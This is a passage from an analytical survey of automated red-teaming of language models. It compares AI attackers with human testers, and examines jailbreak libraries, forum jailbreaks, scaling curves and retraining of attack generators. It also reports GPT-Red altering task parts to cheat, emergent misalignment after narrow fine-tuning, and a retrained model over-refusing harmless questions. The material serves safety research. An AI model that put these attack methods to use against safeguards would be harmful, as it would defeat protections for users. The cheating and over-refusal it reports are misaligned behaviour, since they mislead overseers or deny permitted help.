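The 0.05% success rate is also per attempt, so a program that made 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time.

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more of what ordinary users ask. OpenAI tested for this and found no loss of normal capabilities. In a small experiment inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam asked GPT 6.1 Sol to restore the safety of an open model whose refusals someone had removed. Over 12 hours, it repeatedly wrote training examples, retrained the model and tested the result. On questions it had not used during development, harmful answers fell from 470 of 663 judgments to 1. But refusals of harmless questions rose from none to 25 of 348 judgments, exceeding the researchers' five-percentage-point limit. The chosen version had met that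 limit on the development questions.

### Two companies testing themselves

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red. The company says it deliberately trained malicious skills into the model and keeps it separate from its products so that attackers can't use those skills. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, gave a more dramatic account, reporting that the system "works too well to release". OpenAI's reason is sensible, but withholding the model prevents outsiders from repeating the comparison with people.

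Both companies chose the targets, set the rules for success and arranged the human red-teaming used for comparison. They also had reasons to want a good result. Anthropic had published a goal with a deadline, and it judged whether it had met that goal in its own report on Anvil. OpenAI presented GPT-Red's successes together with a new model that resists its attacks, so the attacker's strength is good publicity for the new model.

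Some of Anthropic's findings are more believable because they were unwelcome to the company, which had no obvious reason to invent them. It reported that Anvil could break its production safeguards on every biology question it tested, and that only people had used 18 of the strategies. The claim that an automated attacker can find serious failures quickly is therefore well supported. The size of its advantage over people is much less certain, because it depends on how many people took part, how long they worked and what they could see. Government testers already get early access to Anthropic's safeguards, and they could check that advantage by comparing Anvil with a new group of experts, with equal access and an agreed budget.

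## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows and how able it is

Anvil and GPT-Red each combined a capable model, trained on much of the web, with detailed feedback and a large number of attempts. Their wins can't show which of these factors mattered. Experiments that change one factor at a time give better evidence. Several groups have swapped the attacking model, taken away its list of known methods or limited its attempts. Nobody seems to have varied the attacker's training text, which would be the most useful experiment for testing the argument about internet text.

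### Abler attackers and abler targets

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first trained 22 open models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that they would stop refusing to attack. The attackers then ran four published attack programs against 29 targets, including models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The programs gave every attacker the same instructions, with tactics chosen by people, and allowed about 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. The study counted an attack on a request as successful if any attempt worked.

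The researchers measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from physics to law. Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their exam scores. This comparison is close to the ideal test of general ability, but like other comparisons of weaker and stronger models, it can't separate reasoning from knowledge. Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted attack success better than scores in science and engineering. This may mean good attackers rely on understanding people, but the evidence is weak because scores in almost every subject correlated strongly with success.

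Abler targets were generally harder to break, so the result for any one target depended on the gap between the two scores. If a is the attacker's score as a fraction and t is the target's, the gap is

δ = ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(t/(1 − t)),

and the success rate s follows

ln(s/(1 − s)) = kδ + b.

This gives an S-shaped curve, with success near 100% when the attacker is much more capable than its target and near zero when it is much less capable. On the median curve, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79, so an attacker as capable as its target succeeds on about 31% of the requests.

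Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well human testers will do against future models, assuming a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. Their constants imply the following success rates.

| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human tester |
|---|---|
| 63% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | Under 1% |

No people took part in the study, so the forecast relies on an assumed exam score, which may have little to do with skill at red teaming. The forecast is also very sensitive to that score near the top of the scale, where four extra points cut the predicted success from 11% to under 1%. The researchers acknowledge that people carry what they learn from one request to the next, whereas the programs started afresh each time. Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety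 training. The general direction is plausible, but the numbers aren't a reliable guide to when human testers will stop being useful.

The curve may also be inaccurate for attackers with special training, because an exam score doesn't measure what that training taught them. A later update to the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with only a billion parameters that, after reinforcement learning, jailbroke much larger models.

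In a more recent experiment, Kurakin and colleagues controlled the attackers' knowledge more tightly by giving several models the same frozen database of strategies and having them attack Gemini 4 Argon. They concluded that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at prompt injection, though they compared only a handful of attackers. Once the prepared strategies ran out, agents running on Gemini 4 Argon checked the shared leaderboard more often than agents running on weaker models. They also settled on promising strategies sooner, so general ability helps partly by improving the search for them.

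### Four reasoning models with written instructions

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested whether models that plan before they answer could attack other models with no human help beyond written instructions. Each of four such models held ten-turn conversations with nine targets on 70 harmful requests. Three other models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success.

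The study is best known for a success rate of 97.14% (68 of 70 requests), which counts a request as broken if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target broke it. If each pairing had an independent 10% chance of breaking a given request, the 36 together would break about 98% of requests, so the reported rate is weak evidence of a typical attacker's ability.

The results for each attacker are more informative, although they also pool the nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Knowledge and reasoning don't help an attacker much if it can't stick to its task. The targets differed just as much. Between them, the four attackers got a top-scoring answer from Claude 4 Sonnet on two requests and from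 DeepSeek-V3 on 63.

When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave top-scoring answers to only three of them. The attackers' conversations clearly made a difference. But the study didn't test ordinary models as attackers under the same conditions, so it can't show that reasoning was the cause.

The study also offers little support for the idea that attackers draw on a large store of tricks from the web. Most of the tactics matched those in the instructions, and the researchers saw "little additional creativity". Rarer tricks might have appeared if the instructions had left tactics out, since a model given a list that works has little need to try others.

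Good instructions can sometimes make up for a weaker attacker. In *Obscure but Effective* (2026), a search program given a set of strategies succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests with each of the three models used to write the attacks, including the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper credits the strategies rather than the model. But success rates this close to 100% left little room for a better attacker to score higher.

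### Attack research with and without a library

*Claudini* (2026) is the clearest test of how much known methods help an attacker. Its agents wrote and revised search algorithms rather than persuasive messages. The algorithms look for a string of characters that, when added to a prompt, makes the target produce a chosen output. They need access to the target's internal calculations, so an outsider couldn't use them directly on a closed commercial model.

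In the full version of the experiment, an agent started with code for 33 earlier methods and a record of how well each had worked. In the reduced version, it started with only one method but could still use the internet. The score was the loss, which measures how far the target is from producing the chosen output. A loss of zero would mean certain success, and some failed methods scored about 12.

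| Agent's model | Best loss with one earlier method | Best loss with 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 |

Both models had probably read about many of the earlier methods during pretraining, since researchers had published them, but that wasn't enough. In the reduced version, Opus 4.6 found a useful method online and adopted it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the one it had. Having access to the material during the task seems to have mattered much more than having read it in pretraining.

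However, the library contained working code and past results as well as ideas, and the agents could start from the strongest earlier method instead of a basic one. The comparison also covers only two models on one task, and the losses were measured on the same examples the agents used to improve their methods.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of earlier methods and tuning the settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to free a search that had got stuck. The combinations beat every earlier method in the library. Against an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content, the best new method succeeded on 80% of 40 requests the agent hadn't seen, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. This supports one step in the argument about internet text, that a model can gain a lot by combining known tactics. But the agents combined research methods supplied as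 code, and developed them through repeated testing.

*Claudini* also compared the agents with Optuna, a standard program that tunes settings automatically. Optuna ran 100 trials with each of 25 earlier methods. Opus 4.6 beat the best of these results with its sixth method and eventually reached a loss ten times lower. The agent needed fewer attempts because it could understand and rewrite the algorithm, whereas Optuna could only adjust settings. The results also depended on the agent's model. With the full library, Kimi K2.6 came close to Opus 4.6, while GLM-5.1 did worse than Optuna.

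Experiments with prompt-based attackers show effects in the same direction, though they look smaller. *LoopTrap* (2026) reports that disabling an attacker's library of successful patterns lowered its success rate by 7.9 percentage points, and that the gap widened over a campaign of 20 episodes. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), removing either the strategy library or the memory of earlier attempts weakened attackers built on two different Claude models. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) compared an attacker with no guidance, one with general advice written by people, and one with advice developed from its own experience. The third succeeded most often in every setting and used the fewest tool calls.

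Attackers therefore do better with more knowledge, but in these three systems much of the useful knowledge came from libraries built from earlier attacks. The results therefore show little about what a model gains from training on internet text.

### The missing experiment on training text

The direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary web text and one on the same text with the attack material removed. Both would then attack the same targets with the same budget. No published study appears to have done this.

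The closest experiment with an attacker compared pretraining with no pretraining. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce gibberish strings that jailbreak Llama 2 7B Chat. One version started from the pretrained weights of Llama 2 7B and the other from random weights, and both then learned from the same successful strings. With 100 tries per request, the pretrained version succeeded on 93% to 96% of requests and the other on 74% to 78%, depending on how many strings they had learned from.

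Pretraining clearly helped the attacker, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that it did so by enabling the model to sort requests into types and match each type with a suitable string. The model was not reusing tricks from the web, because people don't write strings like these. This is evidence that pretraining gives an attacker general skills that would be useful even if its training text had never mentioned jailbreaks. The comparison used a lenient judge, so the success rates may be too high.

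Studies that filter pretraining text provide an analogy. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing documents that might concern dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The resulting models scored far lower than unfiltered models on tests of that subject, but about the same on unrelated tests. They also remained resistant to learning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well.

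By analogy, filtering might stop an attacker from learning a specific trick that appears in only a few documents, but anyone could restore the trick by pasting it into the prompt. That matches the effect of the library in *Claudini*. The analogy is weaker for skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small set of documents and fails for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Novels, news reports and everyday arguments contain persuasion and deceit, so removing jailbreak forums would leave many examples of both in the training text. Their study also tested small models on multiple-choice questions, not on attacking other models.

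Researchers have varied the target's pretraining text more often. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compared targets trained with no toxic text to targets trained with 10% toxic text. An automated attack succeeded on 80% of 200 prompts against the first group and 82% against the second. When the researchers steered the models' internal activity away from toxic output, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. A difference at least that large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in eight.

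A much larger study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), tested how far a target's weaknesses come from its training text. It used 25 pretraining datasets, with three models per dataset that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text. Two copies of each model were then given the same safety training, making 150 models. The choice of dataset accounted for about half of the variation in how often models broke, but had much less influence on which jailbreaks broke them. Per-prompt results correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same pretrained model, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data.

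Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one was most effective on both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data. The best template depended on chance events in training, so nobody could have learned it from the web. But the prompts that were most effective on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another training run. An attacker can therefore find good candidates by reading, but has to try them on the target to find the best one. These models had at most a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

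### Attempts with and without feedback

An experiment by Wallace and colleagues can distinguish between an attacker that learns from its failures and one that simply keeps trying, which contests can't do. They had one fixed attacking model make independent attempts on a GPT-5-series target, then let the same model see the target's responses and revise its attacks. For the same number of queries, the model succeeded more often with feedback, and the advantage grew as the number of queries increased. Since the attacker's training was identical in both conditions, what it learned in training can't explain the difference.

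In the main comparison, on the recreated prompt injection contest, GPT-5.5 with a single attempt and no access to the target did about as well as the human attackers, whose success rate was 13%. Access to the target improved its results considerably. GPT-Red reached 84% and also beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5's weights, so the two have the same pretraining. Early in its training, GPT-Red wrote crude, familiar attacks, and more complex ones appeared only later. However, the human rate appears to be an average over attacks stored in the contest's dataset, so a strong tester could have done much better than 13%.

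Feedback helps less if the attacker can't use it. Panfilov and colleagues tested two fairly weak attackers with different judges scoring their attempts during the attack. Better judges were more accurate at picking out the most promising prompt, but they didn't lead these attackers to write better prompts, and the attackers succeeded on about the same share of requests within 25 attempts.

How much a larger attempt budget helps depends on the target. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), ten attempts per goal were enough to break every goal on Qwen3-8B and 96% of those on Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the budget added almost nothing. Stronger targets needed more attempts. A comparison on weak targets can therefore give similar scores to an attacker that keeps trying and one that stops after a few attempts. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that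 took more queries, which would help distinguish attackers that succeed quickly from those that need many attempts.

Attackers with no understanding at all also improve with more attempts. For Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to a request, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) fits the success rate s after N attempts with a power law,

−ln s = cN^(−d),

where c and d are constants for each target. Success keeps rising, but ever more slowly. In forecasts up to 7,200 attempts, the errors were 6.3% for attacks using images and 2.5% for attacks using audio.

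*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the slow rise to averaging over easy and hard goals, since repeated independent attempts at one goal approach certain success quickly. Suppose half the goals break on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%. Ten attempts break 33% of the goals, 100 break 55% and 1,000 break 82%. By the hundredth attempt, nearly all the easy goals are broken, and almost all further progress comes from the hard ones.

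Such forecasts can easily go wrong. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that success was still rising at 100 attempts, but abandoned forecasting beyond that because attacks succeeded almost every time on some goals and rarely on many others. A person's success rate at 50 attempts is therefore not a sound basis for predicting success over the thousands of attempts a program can make.

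### How much each source explains

Most of the advantage comes from search and practice in the cases researchers have measured. GPT-5.5's single attempt only equalled the human average. GPT-Red had the same pretraining as GPT-5.5, so its rise to 84% must have come from access to the target and training as an attacker. The 2022 Gopher experiment showed the same pattern on a much easier task.

General ability is the second most important factor, largely because it makes search more productive. Opus 4.6 achieved more with six methods than Optuna did with 2,500 trials, and Anvil usually did better when it ran on stronger versions of Claude. Panfilov and colleagues found that ability also helps when the budget is fixed and small. But some capable models, such as Qwen3 235B, are poor attackers, and enough training can make a small model a good one.

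Broad knowledge from web text is the least supported explanation for why models beat human red-teamers. Removing known methods hurt every attacker that researchers tested this way, but the attackers got those methods from a supplied library or from their own earlier attacks. In Anthropic's biology tests, people used more strategies than Anvil and still did worse. Pretraining probably contributes more through general skill with language than through knowledge of attack tricks, but the evidence can't fully separate the two without an experiment on the training text itself.

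## Attack material from online forums and whether to retrain on it

Developers can supplement the attack material in a generator's pretraining data by collecting jailbreaks from online communities, along with the discussion around them, and giving both to the generator after pretraining. Whether this helps depends on how recent the material is, how much of it the generator would have written anyway, and how the developer uses it.

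### What people post

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of such posts, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, with 509 from prompt-sharing websites, 469 from servers on the chat platform Discord, 425 from Reddit and two from an existing dataset.

Most contributors were amateurs, and as in the contests, a few persistent people did much of the serious work on jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 posted jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each, and the most active one refined 36 over 250 days.

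Shen and colleagues grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. About 91% had fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. New families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly. Anyone who collects only public posts will therefore get some attacks months late and probably miss others.

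The sources can also disappear. Reddit closed its main jailbreaking community in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 members, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). It had about 13,500 when Shen and colleagues studied it.

### How quickly the attacks stop working

Shen and colleagues chose 55 jailbreaks from the 11 largest families and combined each with 390 forbidden questions, five times per question. They ran the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table gives success rates per attempt.

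| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, the model was much less likely to answer a question with one of these jailbreaks attached than the same question on its own. (The rate for plain questions is high because many of them asked for things like legal advice or campaign emails, which the model often provided.) The November version refused even simple arithmetic when the researchers attached an old jailbreak, so OpenAI had probably added something that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. A generator that learned to copy them would have done worse than one that just asked the question.

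The ideas behind the jailbreaks stayed effective longer than their wording. Automatic rewording raised the average success rate on the November version from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. Obscure jailbreaks also kept working better than famous ones. Of 129 the researchers sampled from the smaller families, three still worked more than 80% of the time.

The closest recent successor is *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 198 distinct attacks from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord. The study tested each attack in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. Only 2.0% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The prompts, models and scoring all differ from those in the 2023 study, so the two sets of results can't be used to measure a trend.

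It is also somewhat unclear what the 2.0% represents. Gasmi and colleagues report 199,368 tests, far more than 198 attacks would need, and attribute the excess to repeated calls after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and they had 312 attacks before removing near-duplicates. They may have tested the near-duplicates too, which would give widely copied attacks extra weight.

A rate of 2% per attempt could still be a problem for a developer. If each of the 71 forms had an independent 2% chance, at least one would succeed 76% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since different forms of the same attack will often fail together.

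Forum jailbreaks also change slowly, which makes them easy to recognise. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of material from 2023 and ran it on the next nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained the detector every week on its own labels, without new human ones, the share missed fell from 4% to 0.3%. This second comparison used a stricter setting that flagged only one harmless request in a thousand.

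Jailbreaks may actually change faster than this. Many of them came from a website where users voted on them, and Piet and colleagues sampled them in proportion to their votes, so popular old ones kept reappearing. Even so, if a detector trained on a single month of data catches about 95% of later jailbreaks, a generator that imitates forum posts will mostly write attacks that a well-maintained filter already blocks.

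### Four ways to use the material

A developer can put forum material into a generator's weights or leave it outside for the generator to read.

| Use | What the developer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | Trains the model to predict forum posts and the replies to them | The model's general knowledge and style |
| Fine-tuning on attacks | Trains the model on pairs of a goal and an attack that suits it | Which attacks the model writes when asked |
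| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Fine-tunes first, then rewards attacks that succeed | Which attacks the model can discover and strengthen |
| Library | Stores the tactics as text that the model consults during an attack | Only what the model has in front of it |

The choice between them depends partly on the amount of material. The 1,405 jailbreaks from 2023 average 555 tokens each, or about 780,000 tokens in total. That is very little for continued training, where even small experiments use billions of tokens, but a model that accepts a million tokens at once could read the whole collection. In practice, a developer would show the model only the most relevant entries, because reading everything before each attempt would be slow and expensive.

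A library is also much easier to maintain. When a target model's developer blocks a tactic, the tester can delete it from the library in seconds, whereas removing it from a model's weights requires retraining.

### Why retraining could matter

The best case for retraining comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. As in the 2022 Gopher experiment, training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting model writes attack x, r(x) the attack's average reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift, which researchers measure with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best possible result is

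p(x) ∝ p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

Training therefore reweights the attacks the starting model can already write. However long training continues, an attack that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and two attacks with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities.

Suppose a successful attack gets a reward of 1, a failed attack gets 0, and β is about 0.145, so that success multiplies an attack's weight by about 1,000. If only one attack works and its starting probability is one in a million, its final probability is about 0.1%. If the developer first retrains the model on forum material and raises that starting probability to one in a thousand, the final probability is about 50%.

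Even a difference this large may not matter to a tester who needs to see the attack only once, because at 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 attacks still has a 95% chance of including it. Retraining matters more when other attacks also work, because they take probability away from the rare one. Suppose 5% of what the starting model writes already succeeds. Without retraining, the rare attack ends up as about 0.002% of the attacks, and a batch of 3,000 has a 6% chance of including it. With retraining, it ends up as about 1.9% and is almost certain to appear.

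The formula also describes ideal training, whereas a real generator can learn only from attacks it tries. In 100,000 attempts, a tactic with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 10% chance of appearing even once, while one with a one-in-a-thousand probability will appear about 100 times, which gives training plenty of successes to reinforce.

Like retraining, a prompt or a library that describes a tactic can raise the tactic's starting probability. A novelty reward, as in the curiosity experiments, also makes rare attacks more likely. Retraining has a clear advantage only when the model can't use a tactic well from a description, or when the tester doesn't know which tactics to describe.

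### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested parts of this reasoning, although none of the main experiments compares the same generator with and without retraining on forum material.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked for attack tactics in two large collections of real chatbot conversations, keeping 16,854 harmful prompts that had got past a lightly trained model. GPT-4 identified the tactics in each prompt, and the researchers merged similar ones into 5,688 groups. When they analysed 666 of the forum jailbreaks from *Do Anything Now* the same way, they found 510 groups.

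They conclude that ordinary chat logs contain a richer set of tactics. But the logs supplied 25 times as many prompts as the forum posts and only 11 times as many groups of tactics, so the forum posts produced more than twice as many groups per prompt. The per-prompt comparison favors the forum posts, because new groups become harder to find as a collection grows. It therefore remains unclear which source is more varied for its size.

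The researchers then gave a model random selections of the tactics and asked it to disguise harmful requests. They compared the results with PAIR, a published attack in which a model revises its prompt after each reply. On GPT-4, the mined tactics succeeded on 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests and PAIR on 78.6%. The mined tactics did much better on a score for finding up to five distinct attacks per request within 30 tries, with 60.1% against PAIR's 44.9%. On Vicuna, a weaker open model, PAIR had a slightly higher success rate, but the mined tactics had an even larger lead in variety, at 88.1% against 59.5%.

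A library of human tactics therefore seems to help mainly with variety. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also run their own method without the library, because PAIR differs from their method in other ways too.

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested one attacker with and without human strategies. The attacker builds its own library of strategies by comparing pairs of earlier attempts. When one attempt scored higher than the other, a model describes what changed and saves the description as a strategy. Starting with no strategies, the attacker collected 56 with one attacking model and 73 with another. The researchers then added seven human-designed strategies at either of two points in the process. The table shows the share of 400 HarmBench requests for which the attack succeeded, with the human strategies added at whichever point worked better.

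| Attacking model | Target | Own strategies only | With seven human strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | 36.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 73.8% | 81.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | 88.5% | 93.4% |

The gains are modest, and at the other point they were never more than two percentage points. The largest gain is also doubtful, because elsewhere in the paper Liu and colleagues give Gemma's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo without human strategies as 83.8%, which is higher than the result with them. The gains on Llama 2 are small enough to be due to chance. The seven strategies came from academic papers, so the experiment provides little evidence about forum posts.

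Another of their experiments shows that the value of a library depends on the model using it. They gave several attackers the same fixed set of 21 strategies to use against Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 7B, which had built the library, succeeded on 39.2% of requests, and Llama 3 70B succeeded on 57.0%. Replacing a weak attacker with a better model may therefore help more than giving it more strategies. *Claudini*'s library made a far larger difference than the seven human strategies did, but it contained working code and past results.

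*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) used known attacks as a starting point for reinforcement learning. It generated about 2,000 examples from existing jailbreak strategies, each with a plan and a finished attack, and fine-tuned a model on them before rewarding it for success. Prompting the model to plan made no difference before fine-tuning, but afterward planning made its attacks much more successful. This is the best evidence that a model can learn from training, but not from a description, how to turn a strategy into an attack.

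However, researchers have trained other attackers without human examples. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used only prompts generated by a language model. Wallace and colleagues used self-play, rather than a collection of old attacks, to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied.

In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of many kinds of people, which other models had written from web text, and asked it to write harmful requests from each person's point of view. The hardest prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with at most 3% for four existing sets that the researchers class as human red teaming.

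Those four sets consist largely of direct, undisguised questions, so the comparison is not evidence against forum jailbreaks. Diao and colleagues had also kept only prompts that a trained filter predicted would work on all six of their smaller test models. The experiment suggests web text can supply variety even when it contains no attacks, since a nurse and a locksmith will ask for different things.

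The only controlled experiment with forum text in pretraining concerns the model being attacked. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up as much as a quarter of the total.

At 10%, the models' average toxicity score on one test rose from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100. But when the researchers steered the models' internal activity weakly away from toxicity, the score fell to 16.3, compared with 36.3 for models that had seen only clean text. The researchers think that when a model has seen few examples of toxic language, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other ideas. More examples make the representation more distinct, and so easier to find and suppress. Beyond 10%, the benefit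 began to shrink.

The smaller figure is the most relevant to developers of attacker models. Training on more than two billion tokens of abuse raised the toxicity score by a fifth on that test and by about half on another, far less than the thousandfold increase in the example above. Training could increase the use of a rare tactic far more than it increases a general tendency that was already common, but 4chan's insults aren't jailbreaks, and nobody tested these models as attackers.

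### What retraining can cost

Besides learning attacks that developers have already blocked, a retrained attacker can produce less varied attacks. Forum collections contain a lot of role-play, and Diao and colleagues argue that methods that rewrite a fixed set of starting prompts produce prompts close in meaning to the originals.

Suppose that after fine-tuning, 90% of a generator's attacks use forum tactics, so every other tactic becomes ten times rarer. A tactic that used to appear in one in a thousand attacks now appears in one in ten thousand, and its chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 attacks falls from 95% to 26%. Using the original model to generate half of the attacks raises that chance to about 81%.

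Diao and colleagues warn that published sets of attacks may end up in the training text of newer models, which makes those models look safer than they are. If test requests end up in an attacker's training data, the attacker will look more effective than it is. For example, if it breaks 90% of the requests it saw in training and 30% of new ones, its success rate on a test with equal numbers of each will be 60%.

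Splitting the material by date helps, but not enough, because forum jailbreaks change little over time. A prompt from June may be a light rewording of one from March, so testers would also have to keep whole families of jailbreaks out of the training set.

Forum posts contain personal data. Shen and colleagues reported only aggregate results about users and released an anonymised dataset, and Gasmi and colleagues replaced identifying details about their sources with codes. But removing account names doesn't remove what people wrote about themselves or others, and a trained model can repeat it, as the Gopher chatbot did with phone numbers. Private chat logs are riskier because their users may not have expected anyone else to read them. A library carries less privacy risk because a developer can reduce each post to a general description of the tactic.

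Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in general. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025, when fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could lead it to give harmful answers to open-ended questions about unrelated subjects, such as power and society. Later researchers produced the same effect, known as emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. It appeared in several families of models, sometimes after a very small change to the weights. Such a model may still refuse direct harmful requests, so ordinary refusal tests can miss the problem.

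Changing how the training proceeds may not prevent it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in one such case, but none produced a model that clearly behaved better and had learned the narrow task equally well. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

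None of this work trained models on jailbreaks, so an attack generator might not suffer the same effect. That possibility matters more for an agent than for a model that only writes text. GPT-Red, for example, can run commands in a terminal, and Wallace and colleagues had to check its attacks for cheating, such as altering parts of a task that a real attacker couldn't reach. Developers should keep a retrained attacker isolated and test it on ordinary questions as well as on attacks.

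The last danger is that an attack generator could be released. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open model with six billion parameters on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to run bots that posted thousands of messages to the board, and published it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Hugging Face soon blocked downloads, but people who already had copies could keep them. Kilcher's model was good at producing abuse, but a released attack generator could do more damage because it would help people misuse other, much more capable models.

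Some attackers of this kind are already public. The trained model from *Jailbreak-R1* can be downloaded, and *Red-TTT* (2026) used it as one of its starting points. People also sell models without safeguards. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that the security company Sophos found a service called Luciferus for sale by subscription, and that it could write malware.

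A criminal who can rent an uncensored model doesn't need a jailbreak for simple tasks. Releasing a strong attack model would therefore do the most harm where the best commercial models can do things that uncensored ones can't. That is also where developers most need attack models for testing, so they should train them but keep the weights private.

### When each use is worth it

A library is the best first choice for a tester with a capable model. It costs little, avoids the risks of training, and can be updated as targets change. But the tester should store tactics instead of finished prompts, and try each one on the current target. The tester should also remove any tactic that works less often than a plain request. By November 2023, this rule would have removed most of that year's famous jailbreaks.

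Using attack examples as a starting point makes sense for a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning. The developer can easily check whether this is necessary by sampling a few thousand attacks from the untrained generator and looking for the tactics that matter. If a tactic appears several times, reinforcement learning will probably find it without help. If it never appears, even when the prompt describes it, a couple of thousand well-written examples could help substantially.

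Those examples can also come from a developer's own records of expert testers, which are usually newer than forum posts and show the whole exchange, including what failed. In Anthropic's biology tests, people used 18 strategies that did not appear in the sample of Anvil's attacks. Examples of the most successful ones would be more useful than thousands of old role-play prompts, because they fill a known gap.

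Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning afterwards suits testers who need a small, cheap attacker, or whose model refuses to write attacks. The attacker will probably go out of date quickly, and testers should use another generator alongside it for variety.

Continued training on forum text is hard to justify for an attacker model. It needs far more text than the known jailbreaks provide, it carries the greatest privacy risk, and no experiment has shown that it produces better attacks. The same material has clearer uses in defence. *WildTeaming at Scale* turned its tactics into 262,000 examples for training safer models. These include harmless requests that look like attacks, so that the models don't learn to refuse too much. Piet and colleagues' results also support feeding new forum posts to detectors every week.

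A large developer could settle the question of retraining for its own systems with one experiment. It would compare five versions of a single generator: unchanged, given a library of attack material, fine-tuned on that material, fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, and trained with reinforcement learning alone. The last version would show how much the fine-tuning had added to reinforcement learning. All five would attack the same new targets with the same query budget, on goals and jailbreak families that none of them had seen. About 350 goals, fewer than HarmBench contains, would give the developer an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 30% to 40% between two versions.

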